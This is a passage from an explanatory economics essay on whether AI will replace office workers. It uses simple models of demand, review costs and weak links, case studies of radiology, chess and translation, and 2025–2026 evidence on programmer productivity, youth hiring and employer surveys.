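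In practice, the elasticity is unlikely to stay at 1.5 while the price falls a hundredfold. In *A big catch-up*, the economist Diane Coyle (2026) asks how many tax forms anyone wants to fill out. James Bessen, an economic historian of technology, found that machines took over about 98% of the labour needed to make a yard of cloth during the nineteenth century, yet the number of weavers grew because cheap cloth sold so well. Once people had plenty of clothes, further automation reduced employment.

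Rising demand also saves fewer jobs when wages are only part of the price. If wages make up half of it, doubling productivity cuts the price by only a quarter. With a demand elasticity of 1.5, customers then buy 54% more and employment falls by 23%, whereas it would rise by 41% if wages made up the whole price.

### When it pays to remove the reviewer

AI may be able to do all of a task and still make mistakes, so an employer may pay someone to review the results. Say that each review costs *c*, AI gets a share *e* of results wrong, the reviewer catches a share *d* of those mistakes, and each uncaught mistake costs *L*. The reviewer then prevents losses of *e* × *d* × *L* per result. Removing the reviewer saves money if that is less than *c*, which means

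*e* < *c*/(*dL*)

Suppose, for illustration, that a review costs $10 and catches 80% of mistakes.

| Cost of an uncaught mistake | Error rate below which removing the reviewer pays |
|---|---|
| $50 | 25% |
| $1,000 | 1.25% |
| $100,000 | 0.0125%, or 1 in 8,000 |

An employer might therefore stop checking meeting summaries while AI still gets one in five wrong, but keep checking contracts or scans long after it has become more accurate than people. METR's formula for time horizons gives a rough estimate of how long the difference might last. With GPT-5's slope of 0.8, cutting the failure rate on a given task from 20% to 1.25% takes 5.4 doublings of the horizon, or about 19 months at 3.6 months per doubling. Cutting it to 0.0125% takes 13.7 doublings, or just over four years. METR doesn't trust the formula at such high reliability, so these estimates are very uncertain.

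As AI improves and mistakes become rare, reviewers also stop looking carefully. If the reviewer in the example catches only 40% of mistakes instead of 80%, removing the reviewer becomes worthwhile at twice the error rate. Kay Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, adds that people can safely delegate a task only if they understand it well enough to notice when the machine is wrong. A company whose beginners never do the routine work may eventually have nobody who can check it.

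Reviewers can also spoil good results. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of an AI's mistakes but wrongly changes 0.5% of its correct results, and each wrong change does as much harm as a missed mistake. Once the AI's error rate falls below about 0.6%, this reviewer does more harm than good.

Checking also affects which steps of a longer process people keep. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a series of steps that people do themselves, do with AI's help, or leave to AI in unbroken "chains". If AI gets each step right 90% of the time, a chain of ten steps with a single check at the end succeeds 35% of the time, so somebody probably has to check the work along the way too. At 99% per step, the chain succeeds 90% of the time. So a modest improvement at each step can suddenly remove people from the whole process.

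Herbert Simon expected comparative advantage to keep people employed even when machines could do everything. In this model, that protection weakens and can fail for work in the middle of an automated process. A person may have a comparative advantage at step five, but giving them that step would break the chain and add two handovers, one to the person and one back to the machine.

### The weakest link

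The economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model is named after the rubber seal that became brittle in the cold and caused the space shuttle *Challenger* to break apart in 1986. In the model, a product's value depends on the quality of every task multiplied together, so one task done badly can ruin the rest. Gans and Goldfarb apply this model to AI in *O-Ring Automation*. They add that a worker's time is limited, so when a machine takes over one task, the worker can do the others more carefully.

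Suppose a project has ten tasks and succeeds only if all ten go right. A worker with ten hours spends one on each and gets each right 90% of the time, so the project succeeds 35% of the time. Now a machine takes over nine tasks and gets each right 98% of the time. The worker spends all ten hours on the last task and, if errors fall in proportion to the time spent, gets it right 99% of the time. The project now succeeds 83% of the time. Each percentage point added to the worker's success rate also raises the project's chance of success by more than twice as much as before, because the other nine tasks are less likely to fail.

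But if the machine did the last task too, the project would still succeed 82% of the time. The worker's ten hours raise that by about 0.8 percentage points, which is worth $800 on a $100,000 project and $80 on a $10,000 one. If ten hours cost $600, the employer keeps the worker only for the larger project. Once the machine reaches 99%, the worker adds nothing to either project.

The same example shows why automation may take longer than a direct comparison suggests. The machine outperformed the busy worker once it got more than 90% of tasks right, but it needs to get 99% right to match the same worker with one task and plenty of time.

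Growiec shows an equally sharp reversal in a model of the whole economy. As long as people must do at least one essential task, better machines make human work scarcer and raise its share of income towards 100%. Once machines can do every task, the same improvements lower that share towards zero. Growiec illustrates this with Kodak, which employed about 145,300 people at its peak, and Instagram, which started with fifteen. Growiec's other example, Amazon outcompeting the bookshop chain Borders, is weaker because Amazon employs more than a million people.

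The economist Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that *weak links* will slow AI's effect on economic growth. Computers invert matrices (a standard calculation in algebra) extremely fast, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate that if AI continues the historical pattern of automation, US growth will reach only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as computing did, they calculate that growth will explode, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links.

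Weak links protect workers much less than they slow growth. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports one of Jones's illustrative calculations, in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19%. Every office worker in that scenario has lost their job, so someone can accept everything Jones says about growth and still accept step 5.

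The 19% also depends heavily on how well people can substitute one product or task for another. If a share *s* of inputs becomes unlimited and nothing else changes, output in a weak-link model rises by a factor of (1 − *s*)^(−*σ*/(1 − *σ*)), where *σ* measures substitution and is below 1. When *s* is one half, output rises 19% if *σ* is 0.2, but 100% if *σ* is 0.5. Output would rise further if displaced office workers moved into the remaining jobs.

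It is unclear how soon the last weak links will be automated. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) find in *Data-Driven Automation* that even if full automation comes, the share of tasks that people do shrinks very slowly towards the end, following a power law. In the simplest such law, if people still do 10% of tasks after ten years, they do 5% after twenty and 1% only after a hundred. Restrepo instead models an economy in which AI can do all essential work and wages fall to the cost of the computing power that would replace a person. Bara (2025) objects in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* that physical tasks may remain too expensive to automate. That is a good reason to expect work for electricians, but office workers have no such protection in Bara's model.

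### Whether jobs can be taken apart

Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu make the fullest case against step 5 in their book *Messy Jobs* (2026), which Garicano summarises in *The task is not the job* on Silicon Continent. He argues that employers buy bundles of tasks, so AI's effect on a worker depends on how much it costs to separate the tasks AI can do from the rest. A bundle is *weak* if separating them costs little, and AI then takes tasks away from the worker. When separation is expensive, the bundle is *strong*, and AI helps the worker, who still sells the whole service.

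Booking a flight was easy to separate from the rest of a travel agent's job. The number of travel agents in the United States is now more than 60% below its peak around 2000. Those who remain plan complicated trips, and average pay at travel agencies has risen from 87% to 99% of the private-sector average. Accounting jobs differ in how easily their tasks can be separated. In 2013, Frey and Osborne gave accountants and auditors a 94% probability of automation. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics now expects their number to grow by 5% through 2034, while the number of bookkeeping and accounting clerks falls by 6%. Both of the bureau's figures are forecasts, so they don't test the theory.

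Garicano gives three reasons why a bundle may be strong.

- An employer often can't tell in advance which tasks a customer will need. A Chinese customer-service company told Yanhui Wu that constantly switching between AI for the routine parts of a call and people for the delicate ones would cost too much.
- Doing one task can make a worker better at another. A radiologist who has talked to the patient reads the scan better.
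- When a person and a machine produce something together, it is hard to tell who caused a mistake, and clients and regulators want somebody to be responsible.

He adds that managers settle conflicts between people who want different things and make decisions that no contract foresaw. Others accept those decisions partly because the manager can be sued or fired. Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) formalize the argument in a model with two tasks. AI narrows the job in weak bundles, and ordinary displacement follows if demand is inelastic enough, but in strong bundles it improves the work without removing the person.

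The obvious reply is that a system able to do the whole job doesn't need to split it into tasks. The writer Gwern observes that organisations have "human-shaped holes" because only people were available to do the work, which is one reason today's language models fit so poorly. A system that did fit could take over the whole position, including its email account and meetings.

Under this reply, Garicano's first two reasons would favor replacing the worker. If AI could also handle the delicate part of a customer's call, avoiding a switch between AI and a person would be a reason to leave out the person. And an AI that had talked to the patient and read the whole medical record would presumably read the scan better too.

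His third reason, responsibility, holds for longer because it depends on institutions. Garicano accepts that AI could in principle acquire legal standing, but points out that the courts and professional licences behind human responsibility took centuries to build. Regulators have sometimes moved faster. They allow Waymo to run taxis with no driver, and the company answers for its cars. Responsibility also protects fewer jobs than it may seem to, because even if the law requires a qualified accountant to sign every audit, one accountant could sign the work of many AI agents. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, finds that bundling can preserve a senior job while eliminating the junior job that used to include the automated task.

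Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026) describes an *autonomy threshold*, the level of ability at which AI can finish work alone, and compares crossing it to moving from cruise control to a self-driving car. Messier jobs have higher thresholds, but AI could still cross them. If coordination also became easier, AI could take over more tasks and leave only "shells of jobs", which more people could do for less pay.

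The disagreement is therefore mostly about step 4. Current agents struggle with unwritten context and often present faulty work confidently, which are serious weaknesses in a messy job. As long as agents have these weaknesses, *Messy Jobs* is a good guide to what employers will do. But it doesn't give a strong reason to think that office work would survive if AI overcame them.

### Radiology

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten (his full remarks are in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*).

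Ten years later, the United States has about 10% more radiologists and a severe shortage of them, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. In May 2026, employers were advertising 7,469 positions, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. Hinton said in 2025 that he had been talking only about analysing images.

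The first calculation explains part of this. Slashdot's *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists*, a summary of an article by Deena Mousa, reports that radiologists spend 36% of their time interpreting images. If AI did all of that work and nobody had to check it, each radiologist could do 1/(1 − 0.36), or 1.56, times as much. Employment would fall by 20% if the elasticity of demand were 0.5 and rise by 25% if it were 1.5. So even if AI had completely taken over interpreting images, the task Hinton had in mind, it would not have come close to eliminating the profession.

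Missing a tumour is also serious enough to make human checking worthwhile, and US law often requires it. Medicare and Medicaid, the two big public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. The population is ageing and needs more scans, so demand would have grown even without AI.

Hospitals have hardly tried replacing radiologists with AI, so we can't conclude that radiologists have survived AI that can do their work. Mousa notes in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that in 2017 a model called CheXNet could detect pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But according to Slashdot's summary, models can lose up to 20 percentage points of accuracy when used at a different hospital, and only 48% of radiologists use AI at all. The gap between tests and real work therefore explains much of why radiologists still have jobs.

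In a comment that Willison (2025) quotes, Arvind Narayanan says he knows of no identified task at which radiologists still beat AI, and suspects that economists are wrong to treat jobs as bundles of tasks. He adds that people rarely believe a list of tasks captures their own job, but find the idea plausible for jobs they don't understand. His claim about radiologists is hard to reconcile with AI's loss of accuracy in new hospitals, unless "task" means only what a benchmark tests. His doubt about bundles of tasks is a good warning about the formula *β^τ*, because we can't count tasks we haven't noticed.

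The case shows that AI can be very good at a profession's best-known task for years without reducing employment. It is weak evidence about AI that could also examine the patient's history, talk to the surgeon and work reliably in any hospital. One economist quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez likewise considers most jobs reasonably safe unless AI makes a "quantum leap" towards general intelligence. In *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, O'Donnell and Jones (2026) worry more about beginners, because AI may be taking the routine work they used to learn from.

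### Chess

Chess is a much clearer case, because finding a good move is a single task and the result of the game soon shows who did it better. In 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a match in which both players could consult a computer. In 2005, an online tournament allowed any combination of people and machines. Two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won it, ahead of grandmasters who also had chess programs, or *engines*. Kasparov concluded that a good method of working with the machines mattered more than a player's strength or a computer's power.

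For some years, teams of a person and an engine played better chess than engines alone, and people often cited them as a model for the future of work. The engines calculated very well but misjudged some long-term plans, so a person who knew their weaknesses could catch real mistakes. As the engines improved, they made fewer mistakes for people to catch, while people who overruled them still made mistakes. By the late 2010s, a person usually couldn't improve on a top engine's moves, and overruling it tended to do more harm than good. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use engines, nearly all games between the best players now end in a draw.

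For roughly fifteen years, people were useful assistants to chess engines that could already beat them. Those engines improved more slowly than today's language models, so the same period could be much shorter in programming. It could also be longer in work where people can't quickly tell whether overruling the machine was a mistake.

Professional chess players still have jobs because spectators want to watch people. Garicano reports a broader version of this idea from the economist Alex Imas, who expects spending to shift towards teaching, care and live performance, where customers value having a person do the work. In other services, such as tax preparation, few clients care whether a person does the work.

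### Translation

Written translation is a weak bundle of tasks because the client sends a text and gets a text back, and the translator often never meets anyone involved. After neural networks made machine translation much better in the mid-2010s, many agencies began having a machine write the draft and paying a person a lower rate to correct it, which the industry calls *post-editing*.

When a machine takes over expert tasks, a worker's pay can fall even though output rises. Suppose a translator translates 500 words an hour at 12 cents a word, earning $60 an hour. Correcting a machine's draft instead lets the same person finish 800 words an hour, but the agency pays 6 cents a word, or $48 an hour. The translator produces 60% more but earns 20% less. Writing the first draft required some of the translator's expertise, so once a machine does it, more people can compete for the remaining work.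 Autor and Thompson's theory predicts lower pay in this situation.

The available figures fit this, though they are a few years old. In an early 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British writers' union, 36% of translators said they had lost work to generative AI, and 43% said it had reduced the value of their income. People who had lost work may have been more likely to answer. Carl Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes avoided that problem in 2025 by comparing American regions. They found that the number of translators had grown more slowly where people used Google Translate more, and estimated that the country would have had about 28,000 more translation jobs by 2023 without it. The total number of translators still grew over that period, but machine translation slowed the growth.

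People now translate a huge number of restaurant menus, product reviews and private messages that nobody would have paid a translator for. A mistake in a menu does too little harm to make checking worthwhile, so machines do nearly all of this additional work with no human help. The growth didn't create the boom in jobs that the second calculation implies, because that calculation assumes every additional translation still needs some human time.

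Translators have kept more of the work where mistakes can do serious harm or where clients want a particular person's judgment, such as contracts, instructions for medicines and literary novels. Interpreting is also harder to split into separate tasks, because interpreters have to deal with people face to face. Within a single profession, AI has replaced people at some work, made other work cheaper and worse paid, and left some largely unchanged.

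## What has happened so far to output, hiring and jobs

Machine translation has already reduced translators' work and pay. In most other occupations, AI's effects were still hard to see in late 2026. Programmers write far more code than before but release only somewhat more finished software. Employers seem to be hiring fewer young people for work that AI can partly do, though it is unclear how much of the decline AI caused. Few people have lost a job to AI. The record so far would look about the same whether AI remains an assistant or replaces people later.

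### Timing programmers with and without AI

METR ran a trial between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks on open-source projects they already worked on, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected to save time, and afterwards they still believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

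The 19% figure is out of date, since the best models that spring had time horizons of an hour or two. But the trial showed that people can be badly wrong about whether AI is helping them, which is a reason to be careful with surveys about AI at work.

In August 2025, METR began a second trial of newer AI tools, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that the original developers now took 18% less time with AI and the new ones took 4% less. Neither result is statistically significant, because the confidence intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the original developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

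METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants left some tasks out of the study for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made refusing easier.

Leaving tasks out of a trial can hide much of AI's benefit. Suppose a developer has 100 one-hour tasks. AI would halve the time for 40 of them and save 5% on the other 60, which is 23% of the total time. If the developer leaves out 30 of the 40 tasks that AI helps with most, AI would save only 8 hours out of 70 in the trial, or 11%.

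An independent reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tried to correct for this. It starts from an overall speed-up of about 6%, which rises to about 20% under assumptions chosen to favour AI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial no longer works well, both because of the missing tasks and because many developers now run several agents at once, so nobody can tell how long any one task took.

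### From code to finished software

Company records avoid the problem of volunteers but have other weaknesses. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer gave them twelve months to double the number of *pull requests* they completed. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it becomes part of the product.

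The company reached the target in the tenth month. The average developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. To find out how much of this increase was due to AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, then subtracted the change over the same months among developers whose use of AI hadn't changed. By this method, AI multiplied output by 1.46. The rest of the increase came in early 2026 for all developers at once, so it could also be due to AI, or to something else.

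The developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median change grew from 35 lines to 61. But He and colleagues could not assign AI at random, and the developers who used it most may have had the most work to do. Two other statistical methods gave average effects of only 14% and 18% from adopting AI, neither of them significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. They also regard their results as an upper bound for the industry, because this company was keen on AI and put no limit on spending. Its monthly bill for one AI tool rose from $42 per developer to $856 in nine months.

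The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so reviewing became the bottleneck. The company mostly turned to AI reviewers instead of finding more human ones.

| Share of pull requests | Before | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

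The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise. This is mild evidence that the company could safely do without some human review, though the figure would not capture problems that take years to appear, such as code nobody understands. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) found similar pressure elsewhere, with 78% of the 239 developers it surveyed reporting more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common.

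Pull requests are only an intermediate product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) traced the effect of AI all the way to released software, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one from the same calendar week a year earlier, because so many developers were using AI by the time of the study that a fair comparison group was hard to find. The table shows the combined effect of AI that completes lines of code, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone.

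| Stage of production | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The first row probably exaggerates the gain, since AI can produce a lot of code that does little. But even without that row, the increase falls from 180% for commits to 30% for releases.

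Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply in two marketplaces. But total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of the four, and a growing share of new apps has hardly any users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them; the study doesn't establish which. It also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which accounts for a large part of programmers' work.

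The weak-link theory predicts these shrinking gains. People still have to decide what to build, check that it works and release it, and extra code is a poor substitute for that effort. Demirer and colleagues estimate the elasticity of substitution between code and this human effort at 0.25, which is very low. At that value, the simple weak-link formula for output becomes (1 − *s*)^(−1/3), where *s* is the share of inputs that AI makes unlimited.

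| Share of inputs that AI makes unlimited | Output |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 times |
| 90% | 2.2 times |
| 99% | 4.6 times |

If writing code is half of the work, unlimited code raises output by only about 30%, roughly what Demirer and colleagues observed for releases. Their model is more complicated, with a separate stage for each row of the production table, so the close match is partly luck. But the small gain isn't reassuring about the long run, because it depends on people still doing the later stages. The gain grows quickly once AI takes those over too. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI was already doing most of the reviewing.

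The effect on programmers' jobs depends on demand for software. If each developer produces 30% more but customers want no more software than before, companies need 23% fewer developers (1 − 1/1.3). The app marketplaces, where supply grew and use didn't, look close to this case, though consumer apps may be unusual.

AI may also help some developers more than others. According to the Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code*, a study in *Science* found that AI's share of new code in the United States rose from 5% in 2022 to 29% in early 2025. In China it was 12%. Less experienced programmers used AI most, but only experienced ones became more productive. But at He and colleagues' company, the gain was about the same at every level of seniority. If the *Science* study is closer to the truth, employers have a reason to prefer experienced programmers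 to beginners.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most influential evidence on employment comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which uses monthly payroll records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. The paper looks at workers aged 22 to 25 and ranks occupations by how much of the work AI could affect. Software development and customer service rank high.

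*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports the latest figures. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of young workers fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). Nearly half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations.

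Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues see no widespread job losses across the economy. The gap seems to come from employers hiring fewer young people, since young workers aren't leaving or losing their jobs much more often. The gap appears in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they use it to complement their own work.

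The gap is also wider in occupations that depend on *codified* knowledge, which is found in textbooks and manuals, while experienced workers have gained in occupations that depend on *tacit* knowledge, which people pick up through practice. That fits how language models learn, since they are trained on text such as manuals and don't have years of practice dealing with difficult customers.

Critics have suggested other causes. Interest rates rose steeply in 2022 and 2023, technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, and remote work may have made beginners harder to train. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reply in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that interest rates are a poor explanation for why entry-level hiring in exposed occupations fell so much more than other hiring. The gap also persists when they exclude technology companies, and it kept widening long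 after interest rates peaked.

In the 2026 revision of their paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise several of the objections that are harder to answer. The gap shrinks when they compare workers with similar education. Some of the differences began before people used generative AI widely. The gap is larger among ADP's customers than in national surveys, and estimates that adjust for each company's overall hiring now depend more on the exact method. They describe their findings as early indicators and don't claim to have measured AI's causal effect.

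The gap was 15% in July 2025, after 32 months, and 19% eleven months later, so its growth slowed from about 0.47 percentage points a month to 0.36. Over the same eleven months, the best models went from completing tasks that take a person a few hours to completing tasks that take days, while employers' decisions about beginners apparently changed much more slowly.

The gap could have widened even if hiring got no worse after an initial cut. Suppose that everyone starts work at 22 and leaves the age group on turning 26. If employers cut entry-level hiring by 22.5% in November 2022 and kept it at that level, the shortfall in the age group would grow each month as smaller intakes replaced larger ones. It would reach 22.5% × 32/48 = 15% in July 2025 and 20% in June 2026, very close to the real figures. After four years it would stop growing, even though hiring was still depressed. This model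 is crude, but it suggests that a widening gap is weak evidence that the effect is accelerating, and that a stable gap would be weak evidence that it had ended.

SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, notes that researchers have found similar declines in the hiring of young people in exposed jobs in the United States and the United Kingdom since 2022. The British results make purely American explanations less likely, but interest rates rose in both countries and remain a possible explanation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that US administrative data by age and industry are broadly consistent with the ADP figures.

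### Studies that find little or no effect

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for an effect of AI in the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey used to calculate the official US unemployment rate. They chose June, July and August 2026 because recent graduates' unemployment rate is always nearly two percentage points higher in summer, when a new class starts looking for work. They thought that if AI was keeping graduates out of work, the summer of 2026 might be the first in which enough employers used AI for the effect to be visible.

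Fairlie and Wu found no spike in unemployment among young graduates compared with previous summers. Graduates aged 22 to 25 also didn't do significantly worse than older graduates or young people without a degree. Fairlie and Wu then added graduates who said they wanted a job but hadn't recently looked for one, whom official unemployment figures leave out. This raised the rate by almost two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026. They found some evidence, however, that unemployment had risen more in occupations where people can work remotely.

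The household survey covers few recent graduates each month, so it could miss a modest increase. Comparing young graduates with older ones would also hide part of the effect if AI hurt older graduates too.

The two studies may both be right, since they measure different things. Someone who trained as a programmer and now works in a shop reduces employment in exposed occupations but doesn't add to unemployment. If 40% of young workers had been in exposed occupations in 2022 (an invented figure), an 11% fall there and 10% growth elsewhere would leave total youth employment at 0.4 × 0.89 + 0.6 × 1.10 = 1.016, or 1.6% higher than before. The graduate working in a shop may still have lost, for example, the first step of a career and several years of higher pay.

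Fairlie and Wu list four recent studies that find sizeable declines for workers in occupations exposed to AI and four that find limited effects or other causes. The findings may differ partly because most of the data come from a time when few employers used AI heavily.

National totals are even less informative. US employers added only 29,000 jobs in September 2026, and unemployment was 4.2% (EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers* (2026)). Such weak job growth is bad for anyone entering the labour market, whatever its cause. But 4.2% unemployment is low by historical standards, which is hard to reconcile with AI having already put many people out of work.

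Workers also report few job losses from AI. According to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026), the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon had the polling company YouGov ask 1,250 American workers in the summer of 2026 whether they had lost a job to AI since 2023. About 3% said yes. About 6% said they had found a job that didn't exist before AI, and 9% credited AI with a promotion or other advancement.

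About 160 million people work in the United States, so 3% would be nearly five million, though that is still well below the 20 million or so workers whom employers lay off or dismiss in an ordinary year. Workers may also be wrong about why they lost a job, much as METR's developers were wrong about their own speed. And a survey like this misses people who were never hired, because they can't know that an employer decided not to advertise a position.

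### What employers report

Employers know which positions they decided not to fill. For *Working with AI* (2026), published on 23 November, Anthropic's own economists conducted 66 interviews at 58 businesses that use the company's Claude models. Neely (2026) reports the results in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*. Two-thirds of the businesses were hiring less because of AI, and only two described somebody losing a job because the business had eliminated the position. Ten had hired more people because of AI, mainly to introduce it.

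Most of the reduction came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would once have needed. About a third came from not replacing people who resigned. One company used an AI agent to check documents against its approval rules and then cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90%. Another decided it didn't need junior analysts because its executives could now use AI to query the database themselves.

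*AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) reports that many of the companies had also cut back on contractors, especially offshore ones. Most of the other evidence doesn't capture these cuts. A programmer in another country who loses a contract with an American company doesn't appear in ADP's payroll data, the US unemployment rate or a count of layoffs. If AI replaces contractors first, studies of American employees will show the effect late.

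Companies said AI's main value was that it let them produce more with the staff they had, and that the most valuable uses involved reorganising work. Some moved employees to tasks AI couldn't do, such as reviewing code and making sales decisions.

Anthropic designed, ran and paid for this study, and it sells the product that the companies use. It benefits if AI appears useful enough to save on hiring but not responsible for mass layoffs, which is roughly what the interviews found. Managers talking to a supplier about their staff have similar reasons to prefer this account. Some may also blame AI for a hiring freeze they would have ordered anyway. Anthropic chose the companies for variety, so two-thirds of 58 is not an estimate for the whole economy. All of them had already bought Claude, so they probably use AI more than most companies do.

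Five weeks earlier, Anthropic had published a study of its own workforce, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). By August 2026, the agents that employees directed worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. According to a Chinese account of the study, 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026), junior staff made up 27% of technical hires in early 2025 and 9% in 2026, and their share of the technical workforce fell from 21% to 14%.

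The company also tripled in size over the past year. If its technical workforce grew in proportion, then for every 100 technical employees it had before, 21 of them junior, it now has 300, 42 of them junior. The number of junior employees probably doubled, even though their share shrank. If AI caused that smaller share, beginners got fewer jobs there than they would have without AI, but nobody there had to lose a job. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) relays a *Guardian* report in which outside researchers question the motives behind the study and its framing, because Anthropic expected to sell shares to the public soon.

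### How much work people hand over

Another clue is whether people use AI to help with a task or give it the whole task. Anthropic's *Economic Index*, a series of reports on how people use Claude, sorts conversations into five types and groups these as either *automation* or *augmentation* (Anthropic, 2026). Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) gives "translate this into French" as an example of automation and "let's write this report together" as an example of augmentation.

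Conversations on the Claude website have not shifted steadily from augmentation to automation. Augmentation made up 57% of them in early 2025. In Anthropic's September 2025 report, it was down to 47%, behind automation at 49%, and the share of conversations in which people handed over a complete task had risen from 27% to 39%. Anthropic found that augmentation was back up to 52% by November 2025, with automation at 45%. The marketing news site PPC Land reports that augmentation reached 53% in February 2026.

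So there was no steady movement in either direction that year, although the models improved enormously. Anthropic reported in January 2026, however, that businesses that build Claude into their own software mostly used it for automation, as one would expect when a program sends the requests. That share fell sharply in February, but according to PPC Land this reflects a change in how the index classifies such work.

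These shares are a poor measure of replacement. A quick question counts as much as an entire delegated project. Many casual users joined in early 2026, which changes the average even if existing users change nothing. People may also use the website for conversation and delegate mostly in other products, such as coding agents. Someone who delegates a task still has a job. By February 2026, people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in 49% of occupations, and hardly any of those occupations had shrunk noticeably.

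### Why hiring falls before layoffs

A company that needs fewer people can usually shrink by hiring fewer replacements, without dismissing anyone. Suppose it has 1,000 employees and normally hires 150 people a year to replace those who leave. If AI lets 950 people do the same work, the company hires 100 instead. Its workforce shrinks by only 5%, but its hiring falls by a third. If half of its usual hires are beginners and it makes all the cuts among them, it hires 25 beginners instead of 75, a fall of two-thirds.

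The company has to lay people off only if the number it needs falls by more than 150 in a year. AI could therefore remove the need for one in seven workers every year at an employer like this one without causing any layoffs. A company that would otherwise have grown by 10% can avoid layoffs even if AI reduces its need for workers by more than this, because it can also cancel the growth. Layoffs also require severance pay and frighten the experienced staff whose help the company needs to make the AI work. Leaving a vacancy unfilled is much easier to reverse if the AI disappoints. The finance chief of the software company ServiceNow, quoted by Neely, told investors in October that "we're able to not hire as many people".

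Adoption adds a further delay. In an earlier study described in City AM's *Anthropic*, the company predicted that the gap between what AI can do and what employers use it for would last for years, because of legal constraints, the work of connecting AI to existing systems and the need for human oversight. Even at He and colleagues' company, which had enthusiastic managers and no spending limit, output rose by only about 12% when a developer started using AI. Most of the gain came later, as developers used it more. Similarly, companies spent heavily on computers from the 1970s, but productivity rose only after they had reorganised work and trained people.

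The small effects so far can't settle whether AI will assist people or replace them. Someone who expects AI to remain an assistant and someone who expects it to replace people in 2029 would both predict more output, few layoffs and little change in unemployment in 2026. Suppose a person starts out thinking the two outcomes equally likely, and the evidence to date had a 95% chance of appearing if AI will only assist people and an 80% chance if it will replace them after a delay. The probability they assign to eventual replacement then falls from 50% to 46%.

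The record counts heavily against the fastest forecasts. Unemployment among graduates hasn't risen, as it should have by now if AI were going to displace much of the white-collar workforce by 2026. Fairlie and Wu note that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said he expected more displacement by this point. Dario Amodei forecast in 2025 that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear by 2030, which could still happen. But that would be far larger than the 11% fall in jobs among exposed young workers over three and a half years, and employers would have to change their behaviour much faster than they have so far.

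## Which observations would separate continued progress from a plateau

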